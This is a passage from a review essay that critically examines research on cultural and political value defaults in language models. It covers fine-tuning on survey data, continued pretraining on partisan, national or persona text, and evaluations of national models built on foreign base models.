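Tuning can also bring a model closer to a population on average while erasing the differences between people. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) tuned six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on World Values Survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries, or about 8,700 answers if each person answered all 31 of the study's questions. It then gave the models descriptions of other respondents, including their country, age and education, and compared the models' answers with those people's own.

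Their two measures use the same notion of similarity. On a question with unordered options, two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. On an ordered scale with n options, the similarity is

1 − (number of steps between the answers) / (n − 1)

Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answer for a person and that person's real answer. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between the model's answers for people from different countries. Both run from 0 to 100 when multiplied by 100.

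Tuning raised alignment in all six models by 1.7 to 11.9 points. But diversity, which was 37.9 among the real respondents, fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11 in every model. One version of Gemma 2 ended at 0.5, so it gave nearly the same answers for a Nigerian as for a New Zealander. On average, untuned models chose between two and three different options per question, tuned models chose between one and two, and people chose 3.6. Leaving Americans and Australians out of the training data made no consistent difference, so the loss of diversity is not simply due to Western answers outweighing the others.

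Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to training's tendency to find simple, low-rank solutions, in which a network's internal activity varies along only a few independent directions. They suggest that pretraining settles most of this structure and leaves little room for fine-tuning to change it. A model that has to fit the values of 14 countries within that limit will keep the strongest patterns and drop the rest, including the views of minorities.

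To test this, they found the 100 most active neurons in each layer for every question and pooled them over all questions. In most cases, fewer than 10 percent of the neurons in the untuned model's pool remained after tuning. For most models, the new neurons numbered less than half the old pool. The pool therefore shrank by at least 40 percent in those models, which fits the idea of a narrower space.

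But a count of active neurons doesn't measure rank, because a thousand neurons that always rise and fall together vary along one direction, fewer than ten independent neurons would. The smaller pool could also be a result of the flattening instead of its cause, because a model that has learned to treat all questions alike will tend to use the same neurons for all of them. The experiment has no control model tuned on unrelated material, so the shrinkage may have nothing to do with culture. The researchers don't claim to have shown causation.

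The scores may have a simpler explanation. Suppose people in country A choose three unordered options in proportions of 45, 35 and 20 percent, and people in country B in proportions of 40, 30 and 30. A model that reproduces each country's proportions exactly matches a random person from A in 0.45² + 0.35² + 0.20² = 36.5 percent of cases. A model that always picks the first option matches in 45 percent. The diversity between the two countries is 65.5 for the first model and zero for the second. A model therefore scores higher on alignment if it always gives the most common answer, even if it could reproduce how opinion is divided.

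Personal details don't improve a model's guess about a person's judgements very much. According to Hu and Collier, whose work *Cultural Misalignment* reviews, attributes such as gender, age and education explain less than 10 percent of the variation in most subjective judgements. A model given only these details about two people will often make the same best guess for both.

Some of the results don't fit this explanation either. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54 percent of respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the tuned models answered "not very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a cautious choice that stays close to most of the human answers, although "somewhat" would have scored higher by their own measure. On a question about religious services, one version of Qwen3 mostly gave an answer that only 6 percent of people choose. Either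 these models learned the distribution of opinion inaccurately, or their answers didn't reflect what they had learned.

Comparing a tuned model's answer probabilities across countries would help to separate the two explanations. If the model still gives "somewhat" a probability near 54 percent for one country and 30 percent for another, it has kept the differences, and only the way it picks answers hides them. If the probabilities have also become the same for every country, tuning has removed the differences. Researchers could then test the low-rank explanation by varying the rank of the matrices that LoRA adds. If too little capacity is the problem, a higher rank should preserve more diversity.

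A national project also risks flattening differences within its own country. After tuning, the average alignment of Qwen models rose, but their alignment with one Nigerian persona fell from 51.5 to 37.6. A model tuned on the most common Sri Lankan answers might likewise move closer to the views of the country as a whole but further from those of its Tamil minority.

### Values or a way of answering surveys

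A model that improves on questions it hasn't seen may have learned what people in a country value. Its score may also have changed because it learned to use the permitted format, favor certain numbers or settle on one option. Bielik and Qwen both gave higher numerical answers after training on very different populations, which suggests a response habit much more than learned values.

A control experiment by Attia and colleagues shows how large such side effects can be. Besides their two sets of 1,000 examples about Arab customs, they trained the same four models on 980 questions about Arabic language and grammar. The grammar questions raised all four models' scores on a test of Arab cultural knowledge, by 2.4 points on average, while the examples about customs barely changed the average. A higher score on this test therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has learned about Arab culture.

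Fine-tuning on one subject can shift a model's answers on another, as it did from gender to the economy in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. The training answers in that experiment contained arguments, which reveal much more about what sort of person is speaking than a survey answer such as "7" does. A few hundred written answers might therefore move a value default further than a thousand survey responses, though none of the experiments on national values has compared the two.

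Reversing the scale would be an easy way to test whether a model trained on Americans' answers has learned their values or only a habit of choosing high numbers. The model could answer the question about God twice, once with 10 as "very important" and once with 1. If it has learned that many Americans are religious, its answers will move to the other end of the scale with the label. If it has only learned to write higher numbers, its answers will stay high and will look devout in one version and secular in the other.

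## Experiments with continued pretraining on value-laden text

In continued pretraining, a model can learn values only from the opinions in the text. Researchers have run fewer experiments on this than on fine-tuning, and the main ones concern American politics or the behavior of AI systems rather than the values of one country.

### Partisan text and two models from 2019

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, took two models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and trained them further on six collections of text. News outlets and Reddit, an American discussion site, each supplied a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning collection, though the Reddit posts labelled centrist came from forums that aren't about politics.

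The left-leaning Reddit collection had 796,939 posts averaging 44.5 tokens, or about 35 million tokens in total. The centrist collection had about 33 million tokens and the right-leaning one about 47 million, and the news collections were of similar size. These collections are small by the standards of a national project, but RoBERTa's original training text was also small, at about 160 gigabytes, and 35 million tokens are roughly 0.1 percent of that. All authentic Slovene text would be about the same share of Qwen3's pretraining data.

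Feng and colleagues measured the effect with the 62 statements of the Political Compass, which give a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) and an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right). RoBERTa can only fill in missing words, so they left a blank in the sentence "I ... with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree". GPT-2 wrote a response to each statement, and another model classified its stance.

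Models generally moved towards the leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest shift the researchers single out came from the left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. On average, though, the Reddit collections changed its social score by only 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.61, while the news collections changed them by 0.64 and 0.90. The researchers conclude that a model's existing leaning is hard to change.

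These averages probably understate how far the models moved. One of the three Reddit shifts was 6 points, so their average size must be at least 2.0, but the reported average is 1.60. Most likely, that average includes shifts in opposite directions, which partly cancelled out.

They then trained RoBERTa on more text and for more passes to find out whether this could produce an extremely partisan model. Its economic score stayed near the centre, and its social score changed somewhat but never approached the extremes of 10 or −10.

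This does not prove that more text has no further effect on values. A model trained to predict text learns the mix of opinions in it, and people on a left-leaning forum disagree with one another. If 70 percent of the posts on a subject take the liberal side, more posts of the same kind should bring the model to about 70 percent but no further. There is no score for the collection itself. If the left-leaning posts would score −4, RoBERTa had already closed 86 percent of the gap between its original score and theirs, and more of the same text could not have taken it to −10.

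They also divided each collection at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 and found that most models trained on the later text ended up further from the centre. They attribute this to growing polarization, but the amount of text could again explain part of the difference, since the later left-leaning Reddit set had 558,125 posts and the earlier one had 237,525.

RoBERTa and GPT-2 are a poor guide to current models. The version of RoBERTa in the experiment has about 125 million parameters, compared with 8 to 32 billion in many national models, and neither model is an assistant. GPT-2 often failed to address the question. For example, when asked whether a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker, it wrote about women entrepreneurs and whom they would hire. The experiment is still decent evidence that opinionated plain text can move a base model's stance toward the views in the text.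 It provides no evidence about whether the shift would survive the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

There is weak evidence that some effect of partisan training survives later fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, using many thousands of labelled posts and a learning rate five times as high as in the partisan training. The version trained on left-leaning news then scored 89.9 on hate speech against Black people, while the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the left-leaning version scored 86.2 and the right-leaning version 86.9. So traces of the partisan text remained, but they were small, and detecting hate speech is not the same as holding a value.

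### The language and source of the text

National text differs from a model's earlier data in language as well as in opinion. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) tried to separate the two. They trained mT5, a multilingual model from Google, on 2,000 or 10,000 sentences, taken either from English-language news or from Wikipedia, the Bible or the Quran in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian. The paper calls this fine-tuning, but it was really continued pretraining on very little data, because the model had to restore missing stretches of plain text, as in its original training.

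The researchers then tested the model in 13 languages with 237 fill-in-the-blank sentences by Arora and colleagues, each with two possible answers. After training on 2,000 sentences from Wikipedia or the news, the model changed between 7 and 35 percent of its answers, depending on the test language and the text. After training on the Bible or the Quran, it changed between 9 and 43 percent. Training on 10,000 sentences instead of 2,000 usually changed more answers, and Choenni and colleagues conclude that the amount of text mattered more than its language or source.

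This result is less encouraging for national projects than it seems, because encyclopedia articles changed about as many answers as partisan news did, and Reuters, a neutral source, changed the most of any news source. When a question has only two possible answers, a slight change in probability can flip the model's answer, and almost any training will cause such changes. A count of changed answers therefore measures how much training disturbed the model rather than how much the model learned about anyone's values.

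The content of the sentences mattered somewhat on religious questions, where the effects of the Bible and the Quran differed most. But when the researchers traced the changes back to the training sentences, translations of the same sentence rarely had the same influence. Of the 100 sentences that contributed most to a given change, fewer than 5 percent had a counterpart among the most influential sentences in another training language. The researchers suggest that meaning may not be the main cause of the shifts.

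They also report that training mostly brought answers closer to those of real people. But their comparison pools every test language with four countries. When each language is compared only with its own country, the match got worse in three of the four cases. Vietnamese, Urdu and Serbian answers moved away from those of people in Vietnam, Pakistan and Serbia respectively, whether the training text was the Bible or the Quran. Only German answers moved closer to those of people in Germany. Tagalog answers moved closer to those of all four countries, which suggests a general drift rather than the learning of any particular culture.

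In a study of national text, the control model should be trained on neutral text in the same language. Otherwise the language training itself could account for most of the shift.

### Text that states the intended values

The largest experiment of this kind added opinions to the pretraining text instead of relying on those already there. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wrote a constitution, a list of principles for how an AI should behave, and had a Qwen model add short comments on these principles to about 51 million documents, or 10 percent of a pretraining corpus. Each comment is in the first person and reacts to the document so far. It follows a marker that later introduces the assistant's turn in a conversation, so the model being trained can learn the comments as the assistant's own views.

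The comments average 53 tokens and total 2.7 billion, or 0.55 percent of the training text. The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens. They included the comments throughout pretraining for one version, only in midtraining (here the last stage of pretraining) for another, and not at all for others. All versions then received the same instruction tuning on 300,000 conversations, with answers that a Qwen model wrote in the voice of the intended persona.

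At the end of pretraining, the comments seemed to have had little effect. On a multiple-choice test about the constitution, the version trained on them throughout scored 52.1 percent and the ordinary version 49.3 percent, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). After instruction tuning, the scores were 66.7 and 55.2 percent. On moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, the gap in the rate of risky choices grew from 2.8 to 18.2 points. The researchers used different prompts before and after tuning, so scores from the two stages aren't strictly comparable, but both versions were given the same prompts at each stage.

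To find out what had made the difference appear, Minder and colleagues repeated the tuning with the same requests but used the ordinary answers from the source datasets. On the dilemmas, the comments gave a clear extra advantage only when the tuning answers matched the persona. On the constitution test, matching answers helped the commented version only slightly more than the ordinary version, so much of the gap on that test would probably appear after generic tuning too. Generic tuning did not bring out the broader set of values, which had to carry over to unfamiliar situations.

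They also removed every tuning example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model that had seen the comments throughout pretraining still cited those articles at 21 percent of its usual rate, while the ordinary model never did. This is good evidence that a model can retain, after tuning, something it learned only from pretraining text. But citing an article is better evidence of knowledge than of values, because a model could cite one without acting on it.

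The researchers see their results as support for the persona selection theory. That reading is plausible, since tuning brought out a difference that was barely visible before. They also conclude that post-training can't install values that were not learned in pretraining. This goes too far, because their ordinary model, which had seen no comments, also did better on all three main measures when the tuning answers matched the persona.

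### Early and late doses

A national project starts with a finished base model, so all the text it adds comes late in training. The closest comparison is therefore the version of the model that saw the comments only in midtraining. It saw the same comments as the version that had them throughout, but it followed the constitution less well and did not improve on the dilemmas. Its ranking of 16 values also stayed similar to the ordinary model's, with learning and creativity at the top, whereas the models with comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest.

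The disadvantage of adding the comments late grew with scale. Among smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, the one given comments early made about 4 points fewer risky choices than the one given them late. At 500 billion tokens, the difference was 19 points. If the gap kept growing up to the trillions of tokens used to train a current base model, it would be hard to change that model's values with late text. But two model sizes are not enough to establish a trend, and the researchers ran only one configuration of each.

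Late comments made models at least as resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests) as comments throughout pretraining did. Refusing harmful requests may be a simpler behavior that training can add at any time.

According to the review by Minder and colleagues, other recent work also favors early exposure. Baek and colleagues found that seeing specialist data early helps a model adapt to a subject and resist later fine-tuning, and Sam and colleagues found that earlier safety training makes models more robust. Kutasov and colleagues, among others, have studied training on documents that explain the reasons for a desired behavior. A national project could write similar documents about how its assistant thinks about marriage or religion, which would be more direct than hoping the assistant picks up such views from newspapers.

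The form of the text seems to matter too. In an experiment with the smaller models, third-person comments or plain summaries of the documents left scores on the constitution test close to those of the ordinary model. Most national text is in the third person or in the voice of someone other than an AI assistant. If this result holds for larger models, billions of tokens of such text could affect the assistant less than a much smaller amount of commentary in its own voice.

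### A national corpus followed by generic instruction data

Suppose a project trains a foreign base model on billions of tokens of Estonian, then tunes it on translated English conversations. The Estonian text may have taught the model to portray an Estonian with typical local views. But the conversations show the manner and stances of an American assistant, so the model has little reason to connect the assistant with the Estonian character. When a user asks about parental blessing, the answer could be much the same as before.

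In that case, testing the finished model would not show whether the national text had changed nothing or the instruction data had hidden the change. To find out, a project could tune both the original base model and the continued-pretrained one on two sets of conversations, one generic and one by local writers. The table gives invented distances between each model's answers and the population's.

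| | Generic conversations | Local conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| After training on national text | 0.38 | 0.22 |

The national text seems to close only 5 percent of the gap when used with generic conversations (from 0.40 to 0.38), but it closes a third of the remaining gap when used with local ones (from 0.33 to 0.22). A project that tested only generic conversations would wrongly conclude that the text was almost worthless for values. If the last figure were 0.31 instead of 0.22, the national text would have contributed little in either case, and the project would do better to spend its money on writers.

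The experiment by Minder and colleagues makes the first pattern plausible but doesn't show that national text would produce it. Their comments were consistent, written for the purpose and attached to the assistant's own marker. A newspaper archive has none of these advantages. Their late comments also didn't change the models' behavior on the dilemmas, even with matching conversations. A project that starts from a foreign base may therefore have to rely mostly on local conversations to shift the model's values.

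### Political content in existing training data

Experiments on purpose-made text do not show how much ordinary training text bears on values. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training data of three open models and had two language models classify each as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The table gives the results by dataset.

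| Dataset | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| OLMo 3 instruction set | Instruction tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3 preference set | Preference optimization | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

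On average, 5.4 percent of the pretraining documents had a political leaning, compared with about 2.5 percent in the two later sets. The true share is lower because the researchers excluded collections of code and mathematics before sampling. The 5.4 percent figure is far below the 65 percent that Sahu and colleagues labelled as cultural, a much broader category.

The instruction set contains less political text than the pretraining sets, but that text is far more one-sided. Web text exposes a model to people on both sides of an argument, while the instruction examples show one assistant that mostly leans the same way. Under persona selection, the instruction examples should be more effective at setting a default, which matters to a project that reuses a general instruction set.

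Ceron and colleagues also compared the data with the models' own stances. They took 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, covering eight policy issues such as migration and welfare, and collected 2,160 answers per statement from each model. For the data, they calculated the stance on each issue as

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support a policy and O the number that oppose it. If 300 documents support a larger welfare state and 100 oppose it, the stance is 0.5.

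The stances of models correlated with those in their training data at 0.88 on average. For OLMo 3, the correlation was 0.92 between the base model and its pretraining data, and 0.96 between the instruction-tuned model and its instruction set. The direction of the model's stances did not change. This fits the view that pretraining sets the general direction and later training mostly strengthens it.

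However, the correlation is weak evidence of causation, as the researchers acknowledge. It rests on eight policy issues. The stances in the four pretraining datasets are also so highly correlated (0.96 on average) that one model's data would probably predict another model's stances nearly as well as that model's own data would. And since OLMo's instruction set leans in the same direction as its pretraining data, the study doesn't show what happens when the two disagree, as they would in a national model trained on local text and foreign instructions.

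### Why equal volumes of text differ in strength

Two projects can train on the same number of local tokens and get very different results. *EstLLM* (Dorkin, Purason and colleagues, 2026), which describes its data in detail, adapted Llama 3.1 8B to Estonian with a mixture of 35.7 billion tokens, of which only 8.6 billion were Estonian. The Estonian text came from web pages, literature, academic writing and other sources. The rest of the mixture was English text (6.9 billion), code (3.3 billion), mathematics (9.5 billion) and instruction data (7.4 billion). Total training came to 47.9 billion tokens, presumably because of a short warm-up phase on more carefully chosen text.

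The replay of older material is the most obvious reason why 8.6 billion tokens might count for less than they seem to. Replay limits forgetting, but it could also preserve the foreign default. Suppose the local text supports a stance 90 percent of the time and the replayed text 10 percent of the time. If the model treats both as the same kind of text, the probability it learns is

P = w × 0.9 + (1 − w) × 0.1

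where w is the share of local text. With Estonian at 24 percent of the mixture, P is about 29 percent. If local text made up three quarters of the mixture, P would be 70 percent, even if the number of local tokens stayed the same.

A model can easily distinguish Estonian from English, so it may learn to support the stance 90 percent of the time in one language and 10 percent in the other. Replay in English would then protect the foreign default mainly in English. This is another reason to test a national model in both languages.

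Minder and colleagues give an idea of how strong replay can be. When they trained their finished assistants on 60,000 chemistry examples, the models followed the constitution less well and chose risky options more often. Adding only 3,000 safety examples from the earlier tuning reversed most of the decline. Replay in a national project is probably weaker per token, because it uses ordinary English text and mathematics problems rather than examples that deal directly with the behavior in question. But it also makes up a much larger share of the data.

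Meta doesn't publish Llama's training text, so Dorkin and colleagues had to approximate it for the replay data in the Estonian project. Their English text came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style articles and stories written by a Mistral model. Like translated instruction data, such text could carry the outlook of another company's assistant into a national model.

Projects that train on equal amounts of text can also use different learning rates. In the preference experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, a difference in learning rates made it hard to tell what caused the larger shifts.

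The learning rate also matters within a single run, because it usually changes during the run. Dorkin and colleagues raised it at the start, held it constant and then lowered it. Suppose the rate is constant for the first 90 percent of a run and then falls steadily to zero. The model would train on the last 1 percent of the text at an average of one twentieth of the peak rate. However, it would also have less time to forget that text, which would offset some of the effect of the low rate. A low rate may partly explain why late comments had so little effect on values in the experiment by Minder and colleagues, who added them in the stage when developers typically lower the rate.

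The number of weights that training can change matters as well. With LoRA, a weight matrix W changes only by the product of two small matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full training adjusts about 16.8 million weights. With LoRA at rank 16, B and A together have 131,072 weights, or 0.8 percent as many. That can be enough to select a character the model has already learned. It may be too little to learn a new one from billions of tokens, though this is only a guess. In the Sri Lankan experiments, the smaller Qwen model improved more with full training than with LoRA. But those experiments used instruction examples and the test had problems, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison with plain text and a proper test of value defaults.

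Most local text has nothing to do with values. The next table estimates how much politically leaning text the Estonian dose contains if the share is 5.4 percent, as in the pretraining sets that Ceron and colleagues sampled. It again assumes 300 tokens per instruction pair.

| Text | Tokens | Multiple of the small dose |
|---|---|---|
| Whole mixture | 35.7 billion | 23,800 |
| Estonian text | 8.6 billion | 5,700 |
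| Estonian text with a political leaning | 460 million | 310 |
| 766,000 instruction pairs used afterwards | 230 million | 150 |
| 5,000 instruction examples | 1.5 million | 1 |

The third row is a very rough estimate. The 5.4 percent is a share of documents, not tokens, and comes from English text. It also leaves out values that don't fit on a left-right scale, such as attitudes to parental blessing. Still, a pretraining corpus thousands of times as large as a small instruction set may contain only hundreds of times as much relevant text. If the 5,000 examples were all about values, a far larger share of their text would be relevant than of the corpus.

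Political text in Estonian would make up about 1.3 percent of the whole mixture. That could still have an effect, since about 2 percent was enough in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. But the partisan answers in that experiment were all on the same side, whereas Estonian writers disagree with one another. If they are split 60 to 40 on a question, the model should learn that split rather than a firm national view. National text may therefore be better at teaching a model the range of local opinion than at giving it a new default.

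Training on the instruction pairs in the table came after training on the Estonian text, and most of the pairs were in English. Dorkin and colleagues included answers by Estonian language experts, but these were about language, and Gemma 3 generated much of the other Estonian material. They also relied on English material for preference optimization. If the results of Minder and colleagues apply here, this kind of tuning would leave an Estonian character unused.

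The project then took one more step that has no dose in tokens at all. To improve the model's ability to follow instructions, the researchers subtracted the weights of Meta's base model from those of Meta's assistant and added the difference to their own model:

final weights = Estonian assistant + (Meta's assistant − Meta's base model)

Adding the difference between Meta's instruction-tuned and base weights raised the model's score for following instructions in Estonian from 51.7 to 61.4 percent. But that difference contains everything Meta's tuning changed, and nobody can add only the part that concerns following instructions. If the tuning also gave Meta's assistant its stances, adding the difference could bring them back, however much Estonian text the model had been trained on.

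We don't know whether it did, because the project measured language and general ability, not values. After continued pretraining, the model's average on Estonian tests rose from 54.0 to 69.5 percent, with large gains in grammar and trivia, while its English average fell only slightly, from 76.9 to 75.4. These are impressive results for 8.6 billion tokens of Estonian, but they don't show the model's default on parental blessing. However, Dorkin and colleagues produced a separate model after each of three steps: continued pretraining, tuning and adding Meta's weights. Asking each model the same value questions in Estonian and English would be an easy way to find out which step moves the default and whether a later one moves it back.

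## National models built on foreign bases

Most makers of national models test language and general ability, as Dorkin and colleagues did for Estonian. Evidence about the values of released models therefore comes mainly from outsiders, who compare a finished model with its base or with models made elsewhere. Released models were trained on far more local data than those in laboratory experiments, but they also went through more steps, any of which could have changed their answers.

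### SEA-LION on Llama, Gemma and Qwen

For version 3 of SEA-LION, AI Singapore further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a finished assistant, and Google's Gemma 2 9B, a base model. Each received 200 billion tokens of continued pretraining and then 16.8 million instruction pairs. If a pair averages 300 tokens, the instruction data comes to about 5 billion tokens, a fortieth of the continued pretraining data. Of the later models built on Qwen, the 32-billion-parameter one received 100 billion tokens of continued pretraining and the smaller image model received none.

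In *SEA-LION*, the developers report the average score on SEA-HELM, the regional test suite, after almost every step.

| Step | Llama version | Gemma version |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's or Google's own assistant, for comparison | 41.48 | 55.33 |
| 9.5 million pairs, mostly English reasoning, mathematics and code | 50.76 | 56.56 |
| 7.3 million pairs, 5 million of them in regional languages | 59.49 | 66.66 |
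| First merge of weights | 59.36 | 69.26 |
| Second merge (Llama version only) | 58.01 | |
| Preference optimization | 51.30 | 69.37 |
| Final merge | 61.84 | 69.35 |

SEA-HELM tests ability in language understanding, text generation, reasoning, instruction following and conversation. The developers also ran six English tests of ability in subjects such as mathematics and science, but neither these nor SEA-HELM measures values.

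The developers chose the steps based on these scores, which could have unintentionally affected the models' values. Preference optimization on regional data improved the Llama version's conversation but lowered its average score by almost seven points. The team then merged the result with Meta's original assistant, which it had already mixed in once before, and the average rose by more than ten points. If the regional preference data had shifted any stances, this last merge could have undone some of the shift without anyone noticing.

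The developers credit continued pretraining with a gain of 6.05 points for the Llama version, but they started from Meta's assistant and measured the gain against Meta's base model. Part of the gain may therefore come from Meta's tuning, which is how the developers themselves explain the large improvement in instruction following. In a study of values, the same baseline would make the stances of an American assistant look like an effect of Southeast Asian text.

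### Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3 against their base

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models on questions about the United States, France, China, South Korea, Thailand and Norway, each in the country's own language. Two of the models, Typhoon from the Thai company SCBX and Nordic-Llama3 from the research institute AI Sweden, are national or regional versions of Llama 3 8B.

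The first test has between 100 and 227 multiple-choice questions per country, from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. In the second, the models answered open questions about local customs and continued passages from well-known novels. Fifteen native speakers rated the texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written each one. The table gives the share of correct choices and the ratings for cultural fit.

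| Test | Local model | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B (China) | Exaone 3 7.8B (South Korea) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai, multiple choice | 45.8% | 47.1% | 47.6% | 38.8% | 72.7% |
| Thai, open questions | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Thai, stories | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Norwegian, multiple choice | 61.4% | 62.4% | 57.4% | 45.5% | 95.0% |
| Norwegian, open questions | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
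| Norwegian, stories | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

Each local model scored slightly below its base model on multiple-choice questions, and raters placed both below models from China and South Korea. Chae and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning a model on a country's language and culture does not guarantee a better understanding of that country.

The multiple-choice gaps are too small to count as a loss, so local training appears to have made no measurable difference to this kind of knowledge. The Norwegian percentages are consistent with a set of 101 questions, in which case Nordic-Llama3 and its base differ by one question. The Thai percentages are consistent with 227 questions and a difference of three.

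The ratings are not very reliable either. There were fifteen raters across six countries, an average of 2.5 per country, so half a point in the Thai column could be one person's opinion. The Thai raters also gave Llama 3's open answers the lowest possible score for fluency, 1.0, but a 3.5 for cultural fit, and the two scores are hard to reconcile. Typhoon scored 3.0 for fluency, so the local training at least improved its Thai.

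Nordic-Llama3 has a larger gap, but it seems to be a poor assistant in general. It was less fluent than Llama 3 in English as well, and it scored lower on Norwegian customs than Typhoon, a model made for Thailand (1.8 against 2.9). Nordic-Llama3, which comes from AI Sweden, is also meant for the Nordic languages as a group, not just Norwegian.

None of this measures a value default. One of the Thai questions, for example, tests knowledge of Thai manners by asking what a visitor should know about touching people, given that Thais regard some parts of the body as high and others as low.

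### An Arabic version of Llama 2

AceGPT is Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat trained further on Arabic and English data. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) gave the 13-billion-parameter versions of both models 30 World Values Survey questions. They matched 303 Egyptian respondents with 303 Americans of the same sex, age, class, education and marital status, and prompted the models to answer as each of them. They left out cases where both members of a pair had given the same answer.

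An exact match counts the answers identical to the real person's. The partial score also gives credit for near misses on ordered scales.

| Survey and prompt language | Partial score, LLaMA-2-Chat | Partial score, AceGPT | Exact matches, LLaMA-2-Chat | Exact matches, AceGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, in Arabic | 44.7 | 49.5 | 23.3% | 30.6% |
| Egypt, in English | 48.0 | 46.2 | 25.6% | 28.8% |
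| United States, in Arabic | 62.3 | 51.1 | 36.0% | 25.5% |
| United States, in English | 63.9 | 54.6 | 37.4% | 29.9% |

On the partial score, the Arabic training closed about 9 percent of the distance to the Egyptians when the prompt was in Arabic, but slightly widened it when the prompt was in English. The shift away from the Americans was much larger, at 11 points with Arabic prompts and 9 with English prompts. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the model lost some of its knowledge of American culture.

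That may be all that happened in English, where AceGPT's exact matches with Egyptians and Americans are nearly equal (28.8 and 29.9 percent). A model that picked its answers at random would also match both groups equally often, and one that had only become worse at answering as an American would look much the same. The Arabic result is harder to explain this way, because AceGPT matched Egyptians five points more often than Americans, while LLaMA-2-Chat had matched Americans almost thirteen points more often.

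The improvement is modest compared with what a model can achieve without local training. GPT-3.5 scored 50.2 for Egypt, slightly above AceGPT, when AlKhamissi and colleagues asked the questions in Arabic. A longer prompt with instructions to reason like an anthropologist raised its score in English from 48.3 to 51.0. Because every prompt described the person the model was to play, including their region, the experiment measures how well AceGPT imitates an Egyptian and doesn't show how it would answer the same 30 questions by default.

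More Arabic text might not have been enough to change that default. Naous and colleagues, cited by AlKhamissi and colleagues, found Western leanings even in models trained only on Arabic. Text in a national language includes translations, imported news and reviews of foreign films, so a count of local tokens overstates how much of the text reflects a local outlook.

### Defaults compared with people in four Asian countries

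The most direct comparison so far comes from Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* They recruited people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore for a dataset called Re3Culture. They report more than 700 participants in the abstract, while their counts by country add up to 924.

Participants filled in a questionnaire of 21 items about ten broad values from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, tradition and self-direction. Yao and colleagues averaged each person's answers for each value and subtracted the person's overall average, which leaves a profile of priorities. The distance between a model and a population is then

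distance = (|m₁ − p₁| + … + |m₁₀ − p₁₀|) / 10

where m and p are the model's and the population's scores on each value. The answers run from 0 to 5. On this measure the four populations are on average only 0.354 apart, and groups within a country, such as the old and the young, differ by almost as much (0.306). A Japanese model and a Korean one would therefore be aiming at targets about a third of a point apart, and an error of that size in the measurement would hide the difference.

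Yao and colleagues tested three kinds of model.

| Kind | Examples | Cultural training data |
|---|---|---|
| General models | GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 | None specific to the four countries |
| Regional models | Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B, Exaone 4.5, the Japanese Swallow | Chosen by each developer |
| Country-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-27B | 22 versions, each for one country and one dataset | 222 to 2,060 examples |

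The researchers made the third kind themselves with LoRA, training on each dataset three times. Some datasets contain survey answers converted into training examples, others contain questions and answers written by models, and one contains model answers that people had rated highly. At 300 tokens per example, the largest dataset holds only about 620,000 tokens.

In one prompt, they ask for the model's default judgment "without adopting a culture or persona", which is nearly the definition of a value default. In a second, they ask for the values widely shared in the target country, and in a third, they describe an individual from that country. The models answered each questionnaire item up to 20 times under the first two prompts.

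The models' default answers matched the populations poorly. Both kinds of role-play brought all three kinds of model closer, but a substantial gap remained. Random subsets of the participants matched the full sample better than the models did, though people had some advantage here because each subset was part of that sample. Still, neither regional development nor country-specific tuning removed the gap.

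The gain from role-play suggests that the tuned models' default answers still fell short of their best role-play answers. However, the analysis uses English for the default answers and the local language for the role-play, except in Singapore, so some of the gain may come from the change of language. The study also therefore has no default answers in Japanese, Korean or Chinese to compare with the English ones.

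The models' role-played answers varied less than people's did. They were closer to the answers of adults under 45 than to those of older adults, and in Singapore they were closer to those of the Chinese, Indian and Malay communities than to those of smaller groups such as Eurasians. They also matched what participants believed their community valued better than what participants valued themselves. Newspapers and official documents probably have the same slant, since people tend to write about shared norms in public and keep their exceptions private. A national project therefore has to decide whether its model should match people's own values or the values they attribute to their community.

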